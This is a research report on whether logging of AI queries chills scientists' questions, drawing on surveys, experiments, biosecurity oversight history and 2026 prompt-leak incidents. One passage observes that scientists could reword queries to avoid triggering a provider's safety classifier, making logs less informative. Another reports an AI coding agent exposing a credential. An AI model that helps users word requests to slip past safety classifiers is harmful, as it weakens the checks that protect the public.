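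But the way a provider presents the information may matter. *Sharing is Daring*, an experiment on consent, found that prominent notices and consent options could themselves cause chilling effects. Participants also tended to leave data storage on when that was the default, even though deletion cost them little.

Reassuring people about privacy can make them disclose more. Ackfeld, Rohloff and Rzepka (2021), in *Increasing personal data contributions*, randomly varied the messages that asked users of an education website to complete their profiles. Users gave more personal information when the message stressed the public benefit, and more still when it also stressed privacy protection, especially if the information was sensitive. The experiment measured what people actually disclosed, but these users had less to lose than a scientist with an unfiled patent.

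Results may also differ between countries. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, found that perceived surveillance discouraged political expression in Kazakhstan, where people may have more to fear from the state than Swiss internet users do. *Chilling Effects as a Result of Corporate Surveillance* found that Americans were more inclined than Dutch people to change their media habits in response to tracking by companies.

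### Chatbots that remember

Experiments on chatbots are newer and smaller. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 Americans talked to a chatbot twice, about a day apart, once about loneliness and once about hobbies. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a stranger that would not remember the conversation, and to the others as a companion that would.

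Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in comfort or honesty. In conversations about loneliness, people rated their comfort at 5.98 out of 7 with the forgetful chatbot and 5.53 with the other. This difference appeared only when the first conversation was about loneliness. People also wrote more to the forgetful chatbot, about 84 words compared with 71, but this difference could be due to chance. One person who talked to the companion chatbot admitted keeping some answers vague.

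The virologist might similarly not mind logging when she asks for help with an email, but worry about it when she asks about her virus. The experiment is only loosely comparable because the two chatbots had different personalities and neither mentioned that staff might read anything.

*I, Robot?* (2025) provides some evidence of how people react to real logging. Its author, who communicates by typing into a speech device, recorded his own conversations for seven months. Within two weeks, he noticed that he was avoiding words and phrases he would normally use, though this is one person's study of himself.

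#### Removing and faking details

Privacy notices may change what people put in a question. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) studied computer science students using a simulated version of ChatGPT, with and without a panel that stopped each message before it was sent, highlighted sensitive details and offered ways to protect them.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) also used a privacy panel. Seven participants reported that the study had made them think more about privacy and become more cautious. One had started removing private details from prompts or replacing them with fake ones. Fake names in an email do little harm, but if the virologist changed her measurements to protect her invention, she might get the wrong explanation for why her virus grew poorly.

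Human review seems to worry some users in particular. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) describes a user of Google's Bard, now called Gemini, who cited its notice about human reviewers when advising others not to enter private information. According to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Google now tells Gemini users, "Don't enter confidential information or any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see." A virologist who leaves confidential measurements out of a query after reading this is following Google's instructions.

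Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, states that uncertainty about confidentiality makes users censor themselves, but he compared companies' policies and interfaces, not users' behaviour. However, DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts tell chatbots things they keep from other people* (2026) reports that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in showing that people share too much. The figure also doesn't show what else users would have shared if they had been sure that nobody could read it.

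### What people report in surveys

#### PEN's survey of writers

PEN American Center, an association of writers, surveyed its members in October 2013, four months after Snowden's disclosures. PEN's *NSA Surveillance Drives U.S. Writers to Self-Censor* (2013) reports that 85% of respondents were worried about government surveillance of Americans. Far fewer, 16%, had avoided searches or websites on controversial or suspicious subjects because they thought the government was monitoring them, and another 12% had seriously considered it. For the same reason, 24% had avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails, and another 9% had seriously considered it.

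Among writers under 50, 37% had avoided such searches or seriously considered it, compared with 24% of older writers. One writer abandoned an idea for a book about Cold War civil defence because they worried about how searches for "nuclear blast" and "radiation" would look. A virologist might abandon a research idea for a similar reason.

Only 528 of the 6,570 people PEN invited completed the survey, about 8%. The 16% who had avoided searches are therefore about 84 people. If nobody else PEN invited had avoided searches, the true share would be 1.3%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows why PEN's stated margin of error of four percentage points is misleading. The margin accounts for chance but not for differences between the people who answered and those who didn't.

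PEN's distinction between worrying, considering and acting would be useful in a survey of scientists. The survey could ask whether, in the past year, they had left out data, reworded a question, used another tool or dropped a question because they thought a provider might keep or read their queries. Asking only whether they are concerned about confidentiality would not show whether logging affects their work.

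#### Penney's comparison of different threats

Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked 1,212 American internet users in March 2014 how they would react to several hypothetical situations. The table shows how many strongly or somewhat agreed that they would be more careful.

| Situation | More careful about searches | More careful about what they say |
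|---|---|---|
| The government monitors online activity | 78% | 78% |
| A friend posts about receiving a legal warning | 77% | 76% |
| An internet company monitors online activity | 65% | 61% |
| They receive a legal warning themselves | 59% | 81% |

Monitoring by a company, which is closest to an AI provider's logging, worried people less than government monitoring did. Nearly two-thirds still expected to search more carefully under it, though only 26% strongly agreed that they would. Younger people were slightly more likely to expect this.

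The friend's warning had almost as much effect on searches as government surveillance, so news that a provider had suspended one virologist could well deter others. But the warning was about illegal downloads, which people often find by searching, so a warning about another subject might have had less effect.

#### People with a strong reason to ask

Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026) surveyed 898 Swiss internet users for *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*. People who were more aware of data collection generally reported holding back more, and this relationship was no weaker among those who felt a stronger need to search or communicate online. The finding is relevant to whether scientists who badly need an answer will ask despite logging, but the survey covered everyday internet use, where people rarely depend on an answer to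 do their jobs. It also took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show that awareness caused people to hold back.

### Why intentions and behaviour differ

Surveys can exaggerate chilling effects. Respondents can easily agree that they would be "more careful" if monitored, but a virologist who actually holds back a question loses a useful answer each time. Being careful also sounds sensible, so few people would want to reject the phrase. A scientist who pastes confidential data into a chatbot against her employer's rules has a further reason to claim that she is careful.

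Surveys can also miss people who are chilled. PEN acknowledged that the members most worried about online surveillance may have avoided its online survey, and one respondent said the survey made them nervous. People may also not notice small changes in their own behaviour. When Festic and colleagues interviewed 33 of their participants in groups, some described second thoughts and slight adjustments that are hard to measure.

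Experiments can underestimate the effect for other reasons. Some of the interviewed participants thought they held back more in everyday life than in the study, because they trusted the university that ran it. All the participants already knew something about data collection, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder. This may partly explain why 20% to 45% of Swiss users in an earlier survey reported holding back from various online activities, while the articles changed behaviour by only a few percentage points.

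### A trial with working scientists

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned working scientists to different logging notices. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) offers a possible model. In that study, 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that always took their side, and only the banner above the chat varied. The warnings changed people's opinions of the chatbot but not its influence on them. A logging notice might likewise change what scientists think of a tool without changing what they ask, so a trial of such notices would have to record their questions.

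The trial could have four groups:

| Group | Notice above the chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary terms | No extra notice |
| No retention | Software checks each question and then deletes it |
| Retention | Software checks each question and stores it for 30 days, but no person reads it |
| Human review | Software stores each question for 30 days, and staff may read any that it flags |

Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of storage, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of a possible human reader. The first group would show whether even a reassuring notice makes scientists more cautious. Everyone in a laboratory should see the same notice, because colleagues talk to each other.

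#### Detecting a question that nobody asked

Each scientist would receive the same ten research problems over several weeks, with a folder of invented but realistic unpublished data. One problem might be about a weakened vaccine virus that grows poorly. Biosecurity experts would choose problems that sound sensitive but have harmless answers. The researchers would know in advance which question would help most with each problem, so they could tell when someone had avoided it. They would also pay for correct solutions, so that being cautious could lose scientists money.

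The main outcome would be the share of problems for which a scientist asked the full question, including the relevant data. The researchers would also record vaguer questions, altered data, use of other sources and whether the final solution was correct. Of these additional measures, correctness matters most because it would show whether displacement had harmed the work.

Scientists working with invented data would not fear losing a real patent. They could therefore also use the tool for their own work, and the researchers could count how many sensitive questions the scientists asked.

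The notices in a trial about logging would have to be true. Cox and colleagues stored what people typed to both chatbots, including the one that users were told would forget. Software could instead sort each question into a category on arrival and save only the category.

Participants could complete the eight-item questionnaire on corporate surveillance from *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) after the last problem, since asking earlier might make them more cautious. *Measuring Privacy Behavior with Donated Data* leaves a week between its privacy survey and its request for people's Instagram data for a similar reason. The researchers could then compare the scientists' answers with their behavior.

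#### How many scientists it would need

Suppose that 60% of full questions survive when the tool stores nothing, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% when it does. Because they are making two main comparisons, they use a stricter significance threshold of 0.025 for each. Each group then needs this many scientists:

9.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] ÷ m

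- 9.5 follows from the chosen threshold and the 80% chance of detection.
- p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.6 and 0.5.
- m is the number of problems per scientist, 10.
- ρ is how similar one person's responses are to each other. Festic and colleagues found values from 0.39 to 0.47, so 0.45 is a reasonable guess.

The result is about 235, or 305 after adding 10% because people in the same laboratory behave alike and allowing for 15% to drop out. The table shows how the number varies with the effect size.

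| Share asking the full question | Scientists per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 60% to 45% | 135 | 540 |
| Falls from 60% to 50% | 305 | 1,220 |
| Falls from 60% to 56.6% | about 2,600 | about 10,400 |

The last row assumes an effect as small as the one on searches in the Swiss experiment. Even the sample in the middle row would be difficult to recruit. If scientists responded at the same rate as PEN's members, the researchers would have to invite about 15,000. Giving each scientist 20 problems instead of 10 would reduce the number of scientists needed by only about 5%, because one person's responses tend to be similar.

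The researchers could detect small effects with fewer participants by showing each scientist two notices, with five problems under each. On the same assumptions, about 520 scientists would be enough to detect the smallest effect in the table for one comparison. But a scientist who read in the first notice that staff might open her questions could still be cautious under the second, and the trial would then underestimate the effect.

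## How scientists have responded to oversight of sensitive research

Scientists' reactions to earlier scrutiny are the closest evidence of how they might react to query logs. Since 2001, the US government has tightened its control of dangerous pathogens, politicians have attacked individual research grants, and federal agencies have investigated hundreds of scientists with ties to China. Researchers later studied how scientists responded in each case. The scientists in these studies had careers and grants to lose, unlike most people in the studies of Wikipedia readers and Google searches.

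### Dangerous pathogens after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and, in 2002, the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act. These laws tightened control of "select agents", about 60 pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons. Laboratories had to document how they guarded, transported and used these agents, and scientists who mishandled them could face fines or prison. According to *Pathogen Security*, the scientists Casadevall and Relman warned that such policies might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable.

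In a 2010 study, Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for this kind of harm in the scientific literature. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws, and recorded who had written them and with whom. They compared these with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent.

The field grew after 2002, with more papers, authors and newcomers. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) also reports that there was no mass exodus of US scientists and that no "gatekeeper" institutions came to control the work. But authors entered and left the field faster than before, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Some scientists may have quit because of the rules, while others may have come for the new funding, published once or twice and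 left.

The largest change was in the cost of each paper. According to Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, scientists published an average of 17 papers on anthrax per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterwards, so the funding per paper rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. For Ebola, it roughly doubled. The rules probably don't explain all of this, because funding surged in the same period, and a field that suddenly receives much more money spends some of it on buildings and on people who haven't published yet.

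#### Paperwork and fear

Compliance accounted for some of the extra cost. Scientists told Elizabeth Casman, one of Dias's co-authors, that research money was going on guards, security cameras and walls. Some said the paperwork had doubled the time their work took. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a few drops of virus between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, told Grant that in 1998 she had needed about a month to get clearance for a top-security laboratory. By 2010, a new colleague needed six to nine months just to enter a lower-level laboratory for training.

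Even a scientist who feared nothing would have faced these burdens, and some people avoided them by giving up part of their work. The Scientist's *Select agent security clearance stymies research* describes John Galgiani, an Arizona microbiologist who studied Valley fever, a lung disease that affects about 50,000 people a year. Laboratories that used to send him strains from patients began destroying the strains because the new rules made handling and transporting them so burdensome. His research came to a halt, though the laboratories probably lost little.

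Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that some prominent biologists were also afraid after the first prosecutions. According to Miller's *Caught in Political Crosshairs*, the FBI pursued Thomas Butler, a plague expert at Texas Tech University, and kept the Ebola researcher Steven Hatfill under constant surveillance during its anthrax investigation. The government later cleared Hatfill.

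One of Dias's results may reflect fear, though paper counts do not measure it directly. US and foreign scientists collaborated less on anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, even though rules about possessing the bacteria should have affected that research least. Some scientists may have avoided any foreign project with "anthrax" in its name. But collaboration on Ebola grew, so scientists were not avoiding foreign partners in general.

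Query logging creates almost no paperwork for the virologist, so the rise in cost per paper is weak evidence about the effects of logging. The rise is more relevant to the duties that verified access places on a company.

### Grants attacked in Congress

In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied scientists who faced political criticism but no new rules, so the effects of fear are easier to separate from the burden of compliance.

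In July 2003, Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Four of the grants were for studies of sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That October, members of Congress asked the NIH to justify ten grants, but a committee employee sent the agency the wrong document, which listed more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore the list. The agency reviewed every grant anyway, found them all scientifically sound and kept funding them.

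Two to three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists and then sent a survey to all 162 whose grants had come under attack, of whom 82 replied.

| Response to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later NIH applications | 51% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Dropped a study or chose not to renew it | 17% |
| Reframed a study to make it less sensitive | 7% |
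| Changed jobs or left academic research | 5% |

Kempner's abstract states that a quarter of the scientists eliminated entire topics, but this figure combines the 17% who dropped studies with the 7% who reframed them. Even if none of the scientists who didn't respond to the survey had dropped a study, the share who did would still be about 9% of all the scientists under attack. The same calculation for PEN's survey of writers gave only 1.3%.

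Kempner acknowledged that her study could not show cause and effect. She had no comparison group, and the scientists were recalling decisions from years earlier. All scientists also adapt their proposals to what funders want. Those who replied may not have been typical, which could have skewed the results in either direction. Eight people were enthusiastic about the study, while three refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena their answers.

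#### Changing the words

Most of the scientists assumed that the coalition had found them by searching the NIH's public database for keywords. Many so deleted words such as "AIDS", "gay" and "needle-exchange" from their applications, often on the advice of NIH staff, and carried on with much the same research. One interviewee who studied sex workers now described them as "women at risk". Seventy-four of the 82 had applied to the NIH again by the time of the survey, since only federal grants could pay for the large projects they wanted to do.

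The virologist might likewise reword her questions if she thinks a safety classifier reacts to particular words. But this could make her look more like someone disguising a threat as routine research.

Rewording also made the oversight less useful. Kempner found that once scientists had removed the keywords, it was difficult to tell from the database whether the NIH was funding less research on sexuality. Query logs could become less informative in the same way if enough scientists learned to word their queries to avoid triggering the classifier.

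Some scientists reacted with defiance. About 10% felt pride when they learned that they were on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several called being listed a "badge of honor", though they also censored their applications. Their colleagues could see who was on the list and sympathise. A scientist who loses an AI account is less likely to get that support, because nobody else can see why the account was flagged.

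### Investigations of ties to China

In 2018, the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to counter Chinese espionage. The department charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Some of the prosecutions failed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022.

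The NIH began its own investigations in 2018, mostly of scientists who might not have disclosed foreign support. By July 2021, the cases made public involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% of these cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigations.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. It found general fear and anxiety that led scientists to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. The team also tracked migration through authors' addresses on more than 2.3 million papers and found a steady increase in scientists returning to China. Better opportunities in China may have attracted some of them, so the study is stronger evidence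 of fear than of its consequences.

#### The effect on output

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared the later publications of two groups of US life scientists: 35,140 who had written papers with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked with scientists in other foreign countries but not in China. Researchers could use the same method to study Anthropic's 30-day rule.

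| Scientists | Citations per year's papers, 2015–2018 | Citations per year's papers, 2019–2021 | Later figure as a share of earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ties to China | 384 | 147 | 38% |
| With ties to other countries only | 114 | 48 | 42% |

Both groups' figures fell because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. If the scientists with ties to China had kept pace with the others, they would have had about 161 citations in the later period. They had 147, about 9% fewer. After adjusting for earlier productivity and other differences, Jia and colleagues estimated the shortfall at 10.5%. The number of papers in the life sciences fell by only about 2%.

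Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers had become worse or other scientists had become reluctant to cite them. The pandemic also disrupted work with China from 2020, although the gap between the groups had already begun to narrow in 2019. Citations fell most in fields that relied heavily on NIH money or Chinese partners, a pattern that the investigations explain better than the pandemic does.

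Direct punishment can explain only a small part of the fall. Even if all 214 scientists in the disclosed cases belonged to the China group, they would make up 0.6% of that group. The effect was also no larger at universities with publicly reported investigations.

Interviews with 12 scientists suggested three causes: lost NIH funding, the loss of students and collaborators from China, and reluctance to start new projects there. Some said they could still work with Chinese institutions while holding US grants, but that any mistake in their reporting might bring intense scrutiny. Schauer's theory predicts this kind of caution about lawful work. These scientists also had to keep consulting administrators about changing rules, so the effects of fear are hard to separate from those of the compliance burden.

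Scientists in the China group did not make up for their lost joint papers by working more with other countries. Several interviewees had depended on particular equipment or laboratories in China, and some changed their research topics.

Interviewees of Chinese heritage felt the pressure more acutely than others. Logging might likewise have a much larger effect on scientists who expect reviewers to distrust them, which an average across all scientists could hide. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers. The head of the Asian American Scholar Forum responded that written, specific policies help to reduce racial bias. By the same argument, AI providers that do not publish their exact criteria for a flag leave more room for such bias.

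### Reviewing experiments before they begin

A 2012 US policy on dual-use research covered federal agencies' review of the work they funded, and a 2014 policy gave duties to universities and other research institutions. Also in 2014, the government paused some experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and it introduced a new framework in 2017, according to Reason (2025).

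The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined and expanded these rules. Its review process had five main steps:

1. The lead scientist checks whether the work involves a pathogen or toxin that the policy covers and could have a worrying result, such as making a virus spread more easily.
2. She notifies the funding agency when she submits her proposal.
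3. If the agency is considering funding it, a committee at her institution checks her assessment, weighs the risks and benefits, and drafts a plan to reduce the risks.
4. The agency decides whether the benefits justify the risks. If the work could produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen, a panel from the wider government department advises the agency first.
5. The experiment can begin only after the agency approves the plan.

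At a national workshop in October 2024, the biosafety officers, compliance managers and research administrators who would have run this system said the policy's text was too long and raised serious concerns about its clarity. In May 2025, the month the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new one. The White House missed its deadline and issued the replacement in July 2026.

#### The 2026 policy

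The US government's current policy replaces the list of pathogens with a risk assessment that applies to any biological agent. Scientists applying for federal money must state in writing whether their work is, or might become, "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways. Research that meets this definition cannot receive federal funding. If the work only might meet it, an independent body reviews the proposal and should normally respond within 90 days. That body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work raises no such concern.

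A scientist whose funded experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report the danger, she can lose her grant and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. She therefore risks far more by missing a danger than by reporting one that turns out not to exist, and her safest choice may be to avoid the subject altogether.

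Vague rules would make this more likely. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation worry that the wording could complicate the rules. The policy does exclude outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, which should reassure some people.

The policy is still taking effect. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the independent body and until mid-November to publish guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to establish their committees. Under NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency had already flagged as potentially dangerous were to stay paused until NIH's own requirements were in place. Any effect on what scientists choose to study will take longer to appear in published papers.

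#### Plans and questions

Query logging starts with a scientist's first question to an AI tool, which may come months before she decides whether an experiment is worth doing. Dual-use review happens later, when she has an experiment to propose, and DNA suppliers can screen orders later still, when someone tries to obtain the material.

The 2024 and 2026 policies largely do not regulate the earlier, computational stage of research. The 2024 policy offered only voluntary guidance on it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that the 2026 policy sets up a government group to monitor developments in AI and biology but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. If researchers plan to make a virus designed on a computer, the ordinary rules apply to that plan.

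A scientist writing a proposal can also leave out her failed ideas and explain the purpose of the work before anyone judges it. Under the 2026 policy, members of her institution's committee must have no conflict of interest, and the institution must protect sensitive information, for instance through non-disclosure agreements. An AI provider's reviewer sees her questions in the order she typed them, including any she later realised were mistaken.

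But earlier detection can have advantages. Someone planning an attack would not submit a proposal to a university committee, and government review also misses many honest scientists. Federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research unless it involves select agents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). If the virologist's company takes no federal money, the 2026 policy only encourages it to adopt similar procedures. An AI provider's software might then be the first outside check on whether her project is dangerous.

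### The FBI's Library Awareness Program

As early as 1973, the FBI was also seeking information about the reading habits of library users it considered suspicious, particularly foreign diplomats and their agents. This effort became known as the Library Awareness Program. The FBI was most worried about academic libraries because their users could search sophisticated research databases.

The FBI had some grounds for concern. A Soviet employee of the United Nations had reportedly recruited a college student from Queens, New York, to obtain sensitive information from a library.

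The public, and most librarians, learned of the FBI's programme from a *New York Times* article in 1987. New York City libraries that the FBI had visited alerted the state's library association, which contacted the American Library Association. In October, the national association's Intellectual Freedom Committee urged libraries not to break their ethical duty to readers by giving the FBI information. Librarians said they objected only to violating readers' rights, not to helping the FBI in general.

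Major Owens, a New York congressman, opposed the programme, and Congress held hearings in 1988. Don Edwards, who chaired the subcommittee, said that library records "should not be available to intelligence agencies just for the asking". The FBI played down the programme's importance, but later released 37 pages about it in response to a freedom of information request. After the hearings, many institutions adopted formal policies on what to do if the FBI contacted them.

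The affair doesn't provide a measure of any chilling effect. Readers who didn't know about the programme could not have been avoiding it, and the protests after 1987 show what librarians thought, not whether scientists read less. The affair does show why it helps to have someone between the reader and the investigator. Librarians held the records and had a professional duty to readers, so they could refuse investigators' requests. By contrast, an AI provider usually both holds the log and searches it for misuse.

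### How closely these cases resemble query logging

| Case | What overseers examined | Who examined it | What scientists could fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen rules after 2001 | Samples, laboratories and staff | Government agencies, including the FBI | Fines or prison |
| Attacks on NIH grants | Public descriptions of grants | Politicians and a lobbying group | Losing future grants |
| China investigations | Foreign funding and activities | The NIH, the Department of Justice and universities | Losing a grant or job, or prosecution |
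| Dual-use review | Plans for experiments | Institutions, funding agencies and independent reviewers | Delay, refusal or years without federal money |
| Library Awareness Program | Readers' names and habits | The FBI | Suspicion of spying |
| AI query logs | Questions, data and answers | A provider's software and sometimes its staff | Worse answers, a ban or, in egregious cases, a report to the police |

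The library programme collected information most like what the logs contain, but it offers no data on how scientists behaved. Kempner's study is the most useful guide to how scientists might respond to logging, because its participants believed that a search for suspicious words had singled them out. It is less useful for predicting how many would respond, because politicians had already attacked the participants' grants, whereas most of the virologist's colleagues will never be flagged, or at least never hear about it.

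The China investigations show that caution can spread far beyond the people under investigation. But those people risked losing their grants or jobs, whereas the virologist will usually lose no more than her access to one AI tool if she is mistakenly flagged. She can also change providers more easily than they could replace the NIH as a funder. Logging should therefore reduce research output less than the investigations did, unless scientists come to believe that providers routinely pass flags to employers or the police.

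Smaller adjustments could still be common because they take little effort. The virologist only has to leave a table of measurements out of her query, whereas the scientists Kempner studied had to rewrite grant applications. If she got a worse answer as a result and lost a week, the delay probably wouldn't show up in a study that counted papers and citations.

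## Leaks, court orders and intellectual property

A scientist deciding whether to ask an AI tool a question has to guess how likely the log is to leak. She can't estimate that chance from known cases, because nobody counts the queries that stay private, but the cases do show how strangers can come to see a query. Hackers have broken into providers' systems, courts have ordered providers to hand over logs, journalists have requested public employees' chats, and people inside AI companies have read users' chats. How much she loses if her query is exposed depends mostly on patent law, trade-secret law and what she has promised other people.

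### Two million bait prompts

From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos tested whether anyone was reading other people's AI prompts. Moore (2026) announced the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. His team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a web link and login details, such as keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. Each link or login appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt. Dragos could then look up the model, route and privacy setting involved, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

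The bait revealed that attackers were stealing data from three companies that run AI models for other businesses. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the earliest theft dated from mid-July and that none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, and they tried some of the stolen keys within hours. The companies had processed real customers' requests alongside the bait, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

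Dragos did not name the three companies. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many AI providers, responded by dropping three providers. It also announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that 125 access points to particular models no longer qualified for zero data retention (ZDR), though it removed some of these only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems.

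#### How zero retention failed

In two of the breaches, some of the stolen requests had a ZDR setting. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. In the third and largest breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos inferred that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, as KBY Technologies points out, the theft happened before the provider would have applied any retention setting. That may be why the ZDR setting didn't help, but nobody has confirmed this explanation.

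A zero-data-retention promise also covers only the company that makes it. A request sent through a gateway may pass through several companies, and each can read it. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred that included a system it could not identify. One gateway was secretly forwarding some requests to a marketplace where individuals resell access to models, and some sellers recorded what passed through. One seller, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

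Some providers appear to have ignored the setting. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection".

The Chinese company MiniMax explained similar behaviour on 24 November, in response to OpenRouter's announcement. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax's security monitoring system had extracted and stored links from some requests, including ZDR ones, and automatically opened some of the links. MiniMax found no sign that prompts had otherwise reached outsiders. But if the virologist had pasted in a private link to a folder of measurements, the monitoring system could have opened the folder.

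Dragos's method probably misses many readers, because a competitor who quietly studied a vaccine method would not use an Amazon key. But the thieves it caught were looking for passwords and might have had no interest in a virus. The published accounts also don't give the share of tested providers that attackers had breached, so the study can't show how likely a theft is at OpenAI or Anthropic. It does give the virologist's company a good reason to contract directly with the company that runs the model, because fewer businesses then see her questions.

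### Stored samples and live requests

One of the leaks was possible because Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent accidentally published a credential that opened the private store holding them, and that someone then downloaded the samples. The samples came mainly from four days in June and July and included five of the researchers' decoy credentials.

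An intruder at another provider could have read requests that nobody had stored. NEAR AI (2026) reported that someone exploited a flaw in the software that ran its models to gain control of a server. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in "confidential mode". NEAR AI found no indication that the intruder had opened stored Private Chat conversations, but the intruder took chat histories from 18 older AI agents.

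*Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at the hosting company Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion, a note-taking app. A laboratory that kept its notes in such an app might have checked the app's terms without hearing of the hosting company.

### *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to see ChatGPT's answers because they might show the model reproducing their work. In January 2025, the publishers said they were concerned that OpenAI was deleting this evidence. The judge refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

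On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order*, 2025). The software developer Simon Willison explained that this covered supposedly temporary chats and API outputs that OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days. Users who deleted a chat that summer could not make OpenAI erase it.

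OpenAI objected that the order was hard to carry out and conflicted with European data-protection law. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected these objections, noting that OpenAI's terms allowed it to preserve data for legal reasons, according to Dataconomy. OpenAI told customers that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with ZDR. It had no stored text to preserve for the ZDR customers.

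OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 10.9.25 Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside. It also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts the newspaper had flagged (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*).

#### Twenty million conversations

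The publishers also asked for chat logs. They first requested 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI later proposed to search those 20 million and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that 99.99% of the chats were unrelated to the case, which would leave about 2,000 that were related. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her decision, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

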